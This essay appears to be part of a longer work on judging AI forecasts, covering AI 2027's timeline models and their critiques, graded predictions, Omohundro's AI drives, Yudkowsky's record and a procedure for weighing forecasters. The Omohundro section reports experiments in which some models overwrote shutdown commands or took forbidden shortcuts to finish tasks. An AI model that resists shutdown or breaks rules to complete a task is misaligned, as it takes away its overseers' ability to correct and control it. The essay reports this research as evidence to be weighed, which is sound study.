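*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the model behind the date for the superhuman coder. Under its strict definition, a company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the coder as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

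The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods used measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. In early 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three and a half months since 2024, so they chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half. Lifland, who expected real projects to be much harder than METR's tests, estimated ten years.

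They then had to choose the shape of the curve. Each gave a probability of 40% or 45% to accelerating growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest to steady doubling. The choice makes a big difference:

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
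| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model shortened all these waits further, on the assumption that AI would increasingly help with AI research. Research on algorithms would go from about 1.1 times its normal speed to 5.5 times (Jurkovic) or 8.5 times (Lifland) by the time the superhuman coder arrived.

A separate model covered progress from automated coding to superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up from AI. If a step would take people five years and research is going five times as fast, it takes one year, and completing it makes the next step faster. Each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, which is how the scenario fits so much into 2027.

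### FutureSearch's slower forecast

Lifland preferred the second method. It started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, the set of short AI research problems that also featured in the AI Digest survey, and added time for each remaining gap between those problems and real work. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch filled in the same model with their own numbers, and Lifland and Jurkovic published the results next to theirs. These are the central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

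| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects and specialized skills | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The biggest disagreement was about feedback, and FutureSearch had evidence for its view from RE-Bench, where AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and checking the score again, but most real research has no score to check. FutureSearch also expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress, according to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

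Under the benchmarks-and-gaps method, FutureSearch's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2032, Lifland's was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. After they adjusted for factors outside the models, their medians were 2033, 2030 and 2028, respectively. So even Lifland and Jurkovic, the model's two main developers, expected the superhuman coder later than March 2027.

### titotal's critique of the curve

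In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a much harsher assessment. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, had read the code and worked out what the accelerating curve implied. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for all the doublings there could ever be is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

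On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Growing from 15 minutes to a required horizon of a trillion years takes 53 doublings, which would take about 20 years at a steady rate but less than 45 months on the accelerating curve. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

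titotal accepted that a curve like this might do as an approximation over a short stretch, but found little reason to prefer it. Lifland and Jurkovic had picked the 10% without explaining why and had given it no range. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and both fitted closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

There were smaller problems too. The formula for AI's help with research, when run backwards, implied that research had sped up by well over 50% since 2022, though Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model.

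Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty. They admitted that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one argument for acceleration, which titotal had shown supported the opposite conclusion, if anything. They kept their position on the main issue, arguing that nobody has data on many of the things that matter, so a forecaster has to estimate them by intuition or leave them out, and that their model was still the best available. They added that without any built-in acceleration, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still be above 10%. Lifland conceded that having so many freely chosen settings was a reason to distrust the forecast.

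Other readers agreed with parts of the critique. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed it but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* accepted much of it, and its writer had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code.

The defence of intuition seems right, since a forecaster who used only measured quantities couldn't say anything about 2027. But it doesn't justify the curve, because in nearly half the simulations the answer hardly depended on the measurements that were supposed to support it. Much of what looked like extrapolation was therefore the forecasters' judgement.

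Another critic, Peter Johnson, had meanwhile prompted Lifland to revise the model. The new version, dated May 2025, allowed for diminishing returns to research and put a range on the 10%. His median dates for a superhuman coder moved 15 to 18 months later, to early 2029 with one method and early 2030 with the other, though the model still gave a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

The April 2025 forecast scores 8 out of 12 on the six-part scale. It gets full marks for making a checkable claim and for revision. It gets one point on each of the other four parts because METR's tasks were easier than real research, the curve was weakly justified, FutureSearch's objections appeared without an answer, and the wide ranges left out uncertainty about a crucial number. Giving the curve no credit would lower the total to 7.

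### How the predictions fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. At that rate, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

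The individual measures varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. People who had seen only the graph would have thought that progress was well behind the prediction.

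They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025, partly because of a METR trial in which open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the scenario's beginning. By their new estimate, the speedup, which drives the whole scenario, had started more than half a year behind.

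An independent tracker sorted 53 predictions by status. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, 27 in total, or 51%. Another 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 couldn't be tested yet. The 51% is hard to interpret, because "on track" isn't the same as true and some predictions were much easier than others. The tracker's maker also wrote that most of the capability predictions were running late, which is hard to reconcile with only 4 being marked as behind. The more interesting finding was that predictions about security and government had tended to come true early.

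FutureSearch noticed the same thing in its one-year review that month. In the scenario, an AI trained to code turns out to be good at hacking. This closely matches what Anthropic reported in April 2026: its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic restricted the model to about 40 organizations. Other matches are looser. For example, the scenario has individual employees with safety sympathies pushed out of an AI company, which FutureSearch compared to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a whole, which a judge blocked. FutureSearch admits that nobody can measure how many details of a story were right. Still, its forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, so their acknowledgment of the matches carries more weight than a supporter's would. They moved their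 median forecast from 2032 to 2031.

In August the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised its estimate of actual progress to 70–90% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. It also listed clear misses: China had not consolidated its AI projects, OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, and public concern about AI had barely changed in the survey used to track it. The scenario had predicted that OpenBrain would be earning $38 billion a year by September, but Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

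### Marking one's own work

The pace figure depends heavily on the group's own decisions. In February the same results gave between 58% and 84%, depending on the averaging method, partly because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose a figure near the bottom of that range and published a spreadsheet, which makes their figure much more convincing than Kurzweil's 94%.

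The August figure is not fully comparable with the earlier 65%, because the graders first removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 as too old. That is sensible for measuring how fast things are moving now, but it also removed the SWE-bench miss, so part of the rise may reflect the change in what they counted. Some of the descriptive successes were also easy, since the passages on how companies train models were already true when the scenario came out, according to the February grading.

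There is also little independent scoring to compare with the group's own. Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate recent forecasts, but apart from revenue, his evidence is the group's own 70–90% figure. Separate scoring by an optimist and a sceptic would be a better test.

### Later, then earlier

The group has changed its dates several times, and has given its reasons each time:

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
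|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Original models and judgement |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestones differ slightly. The two middle rows are about an AI that can replace a company's programmers, which is a little less demanding than the superhuman coder. The last row is about an AI that can replace all its researchers, which is more demanding.

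The first move mostly corrected mistakes. In one comparison, the rebuilt model of December 2025 put the superhuman coder's arrival five years later than the old model had. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI along the way, one from counting the computing power that experiments need, one from lower projections of computing power and staff, and one from new settings. Only 0.6 of a year came from seeing time horizons grow more slowly than expected. Part of the change came from fixing a bug that had made AI's contribution to research halfway to the superhuman coder 3.06-fold instead of the intended 1.87-fold. FutureSearch had therefore been right in April that the model gave too little weight to research bottlenecks, such as scarce computing power for experiments and diminishing returns.

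The second move followed the evidence more closely. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), after METR improved its tests and newer models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. That change may be right, but it's much harder for others to check.

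The November revision is the boldest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the report in a similar way, but she works at METR, so her reading isn't fully independent.

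The evidence is important but not very firm. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration is due to AI, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold, which leaves a much smaller lead over the scenario, or none.

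The group's August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the report should raise the probability to about 23%. A forecaster who goes higher has to believe that the August model was wrong or that METR's report is more reliable than these rates assume. The group does think its model was wrong somewhere, but its first attempt to find the error was inconclusive. It was reasonable to move the forecasts earlier, but moving everyone's median into 2027 within a week, mainly because of one report about one company, seems too much.

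Even so, the revisions are the best part of the record. They were prompt and public and went in both directions, as one would hope from people who follow the evidence.

### Do good results rescue the model?

If AI 2027 turns out to be nearly right, that won't show that titotal was wrong about the forecasting model, though many people will conclude that it does. The early results barely test the part titotal attacked. According to Todd, AI models reached an 80% time horizon of three hours in April 2026, about 13 months after the forecasting model's starting point. Steady doubling would have taken 16 months and the accelerating curve 14, so both were slightly too slow, and they differ by only two months over that stretch. They diverge sharply later, as the accelerating curve goes to infinity.

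The rebuilt model fixed the bug and allowed for bottlenecks, but by November 2026 its forecasts looked less accurate than the scenario. Restoring the bug would still be a mistake. The original model seems to have had at least one error that made its predicted progress too fast and perhaps others that made it too slow, so some of its accuracy was luck.

The results do support the simpler claim that very fast progress was a serious possibility in April 2025. Kokotajlo and his colleagues believed this partly from judgement and partly from METR's trend, and they deserve credit for it. titotal, who was at first happy to wait for the predictions to fail, should now take that judgement more seriously while keeping every objection to the curve.

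The main prediction is still open, since March 2027 hasn't come. If one person gave the scenario's pace a 20% chance and a sceptic gave it 5%, events moving that fast would favour the first person's forecast by 4 to 1. A slower pace would favour the sceptic's by only about 1.2 to 1, even if many people then called AI 2027 a failed prophecy.

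## How much to trust today's AI risk forecasters

If March 2027 passes without the superhuman coder that AI 2027 describes, the scenario will have missed a date. Many people will stop worrying about the rest of it, although a machine that arrives late can be just as dangerous. A reader deciding how far to trust a forecaster needs to know which claim is in question.

### Dates, capabilities and harm

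Suppose someone says that by 2028 an AI will be able to do all of a company's research, and that it will probably escape its owners' control. If 2028 ends without such an AI, the date was wrong, but the AI could still come in 2033. The warning about control applies only once the AI exists, so nobody can test it before then.

A missed date can still count against a warning if a forecaster based both on the same reasoning. For example, if they expected AI to escape control because it would improve too fast for anyone to correct its faults, slow progress also undermines the warning.

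Forecasters who disagree about harm can agree about capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, argued for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse with no recovery, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work.

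The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30%) that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. This fits the results of the 2022 tournament, in which short-range accuracy did not correlate with views on long-term risk. Accurate predictions of test scores are therefore some reason to trust a forecaster's other predictions about test scores, but a much weaker reason to trust their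 estimate of extinction risk.

The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. Some evidence of that kind now bears on one of the oldest theoretical arguments.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would, "unless explicitly counteracted", try to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid damage and acquire resources.

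One of Omohundro's examples was a chess computer. A machine built only to win at chess would win more games with more hardware and none after being switched off. Resisting shutdown would therefore help it win, and a machine that plans well enough could work this out without anyone programming it to resist. Omohundro didn't say when this would happen, so he can't be proved wrong by a date passing.

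Armstrong and colleagues split his thesis into a weak claim, that such drives could arise in an ordinary AI design, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They found the weak claim well supported, because each step in the argument makes the machine better at achieving the goal it already has. The strong claim needs further assumptions, and they found little support for these in the paper.

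One assumption is that AIs would try to reason better and gain power, although a great many people never do. The human example is weaker evidence against this assumption than it looks, because people have short lives and get tired, so studying less may be a sensible way for them to get what they want. A machine might not have those limits.

Another assumption is that AIs will adopt utility functions, which give every outcome a single score. Omohundro expected this because an agent whose choices don't fit such a function can, in theory, be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. But people's choices don't fit one either, and people rarely lose much this way. An AI might even see adopting one as dangerous, because it would then sacrifice anything the score left out. The drives would also have to be strong enough to override everything else, including any concern for human life.

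Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the paper works much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also thought it useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because people can ask a designer why a particular AI would behave differently. That assessment seems right for 2008, when it was reasonable to say these things could happen but overconfident to say they would.

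Tests on real models have since strengthened the weak claim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming by AI, describes an experiment in which models were told to shut down partway through a set of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. Later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

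Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove that ambiguity in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models realistic computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each job had an approved route and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the approved route, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Models took a permitted shortcut less often when it was useless than when it was useful.

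So models sometimes break rules because it helps with a task, as Omohundro's argument implies. But many of the shortcuts were unrelated to self-protection, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw no sign of coherent planning against users.

The strong claim, that the drives appear whatever the design, has gained much less support. Two of the ten models accounted for about two thirds of the shortcuts, and two others took none. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that resistance to shutdown also varied widely between developers' models, and infers that it comes from training choices and isn't inherent in language models. These differences count against the claim but don't refute it, because Omohundro could answer that developers had counteracted the drives or that the models weren't advanced enough. Allowing both exceptions weakens the claim, since hardly any test could then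 refute it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that neither the theoretical nor the experimental argument yet shows that shutting down AI will be catastrophically difficult. The theoretical argument still needs substantial extra assumptions, and the experimental one needs much more evidence. A reader can therefore be confident that AI systems can resist shutdown, but not about how often or how strongly more capable systems will do so.

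### Yudkowsky's record

By 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that readers should give this view no more weight than that of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of per cent.

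He based his case on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers having deep insights, going down to a basement and building an AI that could reprogram itself and quickly outgrow everyone.

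The reasoning behind these forecasts varied. In 1999 Yudkowsky cited one projection of about 2035 and another expert's figure of 2013, then picked a date earlier than both because of a few laboratory advances, which was poor reasoning even for the time. His 2001 forecast was more modest than it sounds, because he called it a guess and said it depended on funding.

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument matters most, since it was about AI and he had studied the subject for years. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel points out that this may show that the program for a mind could be short, but is little evidence of how much computing power the program would need. Moravec had argued in print ten years earlier that AI progress depended on the growth of computing power, and Hanson told Yudkowsky in the debate that he was underrating its importance.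 Yudkowsky's confidence was therefore too high given the evidence available in 2008, as well as given what happened later.

Garfinkel said that he had picked bad predictions on purpose, had not fully read some of the works he described, and saw about a 50% chance that he would need to correct something. A list chosen this way can't give a failure rate, but it does support his narrower conclusion that Yudkowsky tends to state dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel's complaint that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account isn't quite fair, because Yudkowsky had mocked his own 1999 dates in his 2021 dialogue about Moravec and Cotra. But the lesson Yudkowsky drew was that it is better to be plainly wrong than to avoid error by making vague forecasts, which is no reason to think his later confidence is better founded.

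Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, replied that a mixed record comes with making big claims early, and that people who said nothing in 2008 have no misses to list. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but thought readers should correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's general view a lot of weight, because other people's opinions are mainly useful for showing which arguments deserve attention.

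Rohin Shah, another researcher, objected that decisions also depend on the numbers. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't. If the chance is 50%, it helps in one case in two, so pandemic work is worth 5,000 times as much. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand. Others in the discussion thought Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, but pandemic work is still worth ten times as much at 50% as at 95%.

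Ngo and Shah are both right, but about different uses of a forecaster. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his probabilities. Another commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* took a similar view. He thought Yudkowsky had been about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between 2004 and 2014, but advised readers to move towards Yudkowsky's conclusions without adopting his 99% estimate.

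When many people adopt one person's general view and priorities, they also share that person's mistakes. *The problem of graceful deference* calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but suggests that people who deferred to him put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build such AI.

### The olympiad odds

One of Yudkowsky's few checkable numerical forecasts was settled after Garfinkel wrote. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress, discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had resolved yes.

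Yudkowsky gave 16% for a gold medal and Christiano gave 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Without a gold medal, it would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now lean towards Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%. The result also favours Yudkowsky by about 7 to 1 over the superforecasters, who gave 2.3% the following year. But he too thought gold was unlikely, or at least didn't commit himself to more than 16%.

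Christiano gave several reasons in advance for not reading much into the result. He said that neither man had thought carefully about the question, that he had never worked in the field, that both were hopeful about similar methods, and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The two looked for other disagreements that the next few years would settle, but couldn't find a clear-cut one.

The medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and in 2025 neither model solved it.

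His best contribution was to write down beforehand how a gold medal would change his mind. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. A forecaster who does this can't easily explain the result away afterwards. Neither man's odds were about whether AI would kill people, so the medal isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom.

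### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject both Garfinkel's number and Yudkowsky's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate the risk of extinction by AI is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing similar has happened, and some critics of AI risk forecasts think comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution are no help in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones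 and physicists can estimate the damage. No such theory covers technology and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found ordinary speculation, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

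They also argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't make such a number trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably using the usual logarithmic score.

That figure overstates the problem, because nearly all those forecasts are about likelier events, on which the two agree. Someone who looked only at the events rated 1% could detect the bias with about 2,000 of them, drawn from about 200,000 forecasts in all. But nobody has 2,000 comparable forecasts of AI catastrophes, so the conclusion still holds in practice. It also applies to forecasters who give low numbers. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%,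 there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster looks right.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on extinction risk estimates that nobody can justify. They instead want policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the true risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or to research on extinction forecasts.

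Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she has an interest in the answer. A reader of the original essay made the stronger objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader added that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

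They answer part of this by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the risk.

A policymaker can often avoid choosing a number by working out how high the risk would have to be for a safety measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. The experts' median estimate is 3% and the superforecasters' is 0.38%, so the decision depends on which estimate the policymaker accepts. If a measure with the same effect costs $10 million, it is worthwhile above 0.01%, and both groups should support it. The costs and benefits of real measures are harder to estimate, and extinction has no agreed dollar value, but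 the method still shows which decisions depend on the disputed number.

Forecasters also need to state what precautions they are assuming. Another reader of the essay pointed out that we can calculate the risk from asteroids if people do nothing, but AI has no clear "do nothing" case because companies make it more controllable as part of making it useful. A 1% estimate that assumes strict regulation is not an argument against regulation. The estimate may be low because the forecaster expects people to heed the warnings.

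### Sceptics and company heads

A 0.12% chance of catastrophe is a very confident forecast, because it puts the chance of no catastrophe at 99.88%, and it needs as much justification as a forecast of 20%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project relied partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption has already failed once where people could test it, when superforecasters who started from past rates of change badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. It may still hold for extinction, which requires much more than a capable AI.

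The worried group started from the idea that a more intelligent species often wipes out less intelligent ones when it arrives, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. This is only one example, and it differs from AI in that the mammals hadn't designed the humans. Both groups should get a middling score for their bridging assumptions.

Critics could also compile a list of embarrassing mistakes by people who expected slower or less dangerous progress. Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about computing power and data, but in the same debate he praised Cyc, a project to build intelligence by entering common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end. People who predict every year that nothing terrible will happen deserve very little credit each time they are right.

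Armstrong and colleagues say that chief executives are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however good they are in their own field. The heads of AI companies differ because AI is their field and they see unpublished results. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, they were only slightly too optimistic. But their forecasts are harder to judge because they also need investors to believe that powerful AI is close.

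Suppose a company head would predict human-level AI within five years 90% of the time if the internal evidence supported it, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Hearing the prediction should then multiply the odds that the evidence supports it by only 1.5. If the company lets outsiders check the evidence, its motives matter much less. The same reasoning applies to a company's claim that its own product is safe. A warning that the product is dangerous looks more credible, since it may frighten customers and attract regulators, but it also advertises the product's power.

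People without shares in AI companies have motives too. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in some circles, giving a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment. A writer known for calling AI overhyped would also be embarrassed to change sides. Such motives are a reason to discount a claim made without an argument, but they don't make a published argument any worse, because readers can check it for themselves.

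### Combining the grade with the results

A reader who has graded a forecaster's reasoning and also knows some results can combine the two. Suppose a reliable forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time and an unreliable one's come true half the time. Before seeing the grade or the results, the reader gives even odds that a forecaster is reliable. Suppose also that reliable forecasters are three times as likely as unreliable ones to get a good grade, and a third as likely to get a poor one.

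Clara gets a good grade and then misses a 70% forecast. A reliable forecaster does that 30% of the time and an unreliable one 50%, so the odds that she is reliable are

1 × 3 × (0.3 / 0.5) = 1.8 to 1, or 64%

David gets a poor grade, but his 70% forecast comes true:

1 × (1/3) × (0.7 / 0.5) = 0.47 to 1, or 32%

Clara deserves twice as much trust as David, although she was wrong and he was right. If she keeps missing and he keeps succeeding, two more rounds reverse the order. How soon that happens depends on how much the grade is worth:

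| Results so far | Grade worth 3 to 1 | Grade worth 2 to 1 | Grade worth 1.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clara 75%, David 25% | Clara 67%, David 33% | Clara 60%, David 40% |
| One each | Clara 64%, David 32% | Clara 55%, David 41% | Clara 47%, David 48% |
| Two each | Clara 52%, David 40% | Clara 42%, David 49% | Clara 35%, David 57% |
| Three each | Clara 39%, David 48% | Clara 30%, David 58% | Clara 24%, David 65% |

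Nobody has measured how well a grade predicts accuracy. Three to one is probably too high for forecasts decades ahead, because most of the evidence linking good reasoning to accuracy comes from questions that were settled within a year. At 1.5 to 1, a single round is enough to put David very slightly ahead.

The table also assumes that the results are independent. If each person's three forecasts rested on a single assumption, Clara and David would stay at 64% and 32% with a grade worth 3 to 1. Most AI forecasts are closer to this case than to three separate tests, so grades should matter for longer than the table suggests. The grader also must not know the results, because hindsight would affect the grade and the results would be counted twice.

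A reader's trust in a forecaster is different from the probability the reader should give the forecast event. Suppose Clara and David each give a 70% chance to some new milestone, and the reader would otherwise say 50%. With 64% trust in Clara, the reader should say about 63%. With 32% trust in David, the reader should say about 56%. Doubling the trust moves the estimate by only six or seven points, so who deserves more trust often matters less than the people arguing about it think. Trust makes a much larger difference when forecasters say 99% and 1%, but those are usually forecasts of catastrophe, where a record on milestones is least informative.

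### A procedure for readers and policymakers

1. Separate what the forecaster says about capabilities, dates and harm, and write down the conditions, including any precautions the forecast assumes.
2. Grade the reasoning for each claim from what people could have known when the forecaster made it. Do this before looking up the result, and ask someone who disagrees with you to do the same.
3. Score the results by stated confidence. Treat forecasts that rest on the same assumption as roughly one forecast.
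4. Combine the two, trying a grade worth 3 to 1 and then 1.5 to 1. If that changes who comes out ahead, trust the forecasters about equally.
5. Ask what the forecaster gains if people believe the claim. The more there is to gain, the more of the evidence should be open to outside checks.
6. Use bold and original forecasters to find arguments worth reading, and take probabilities from several people who start from different assumptions.
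7. Before adopting a policy, work out how high the risk must be for it to pay. Start with measures that pay at both the low and the high estimates. For the rest, publish in advance which test results or incidents would lead you to tighten or drop them.
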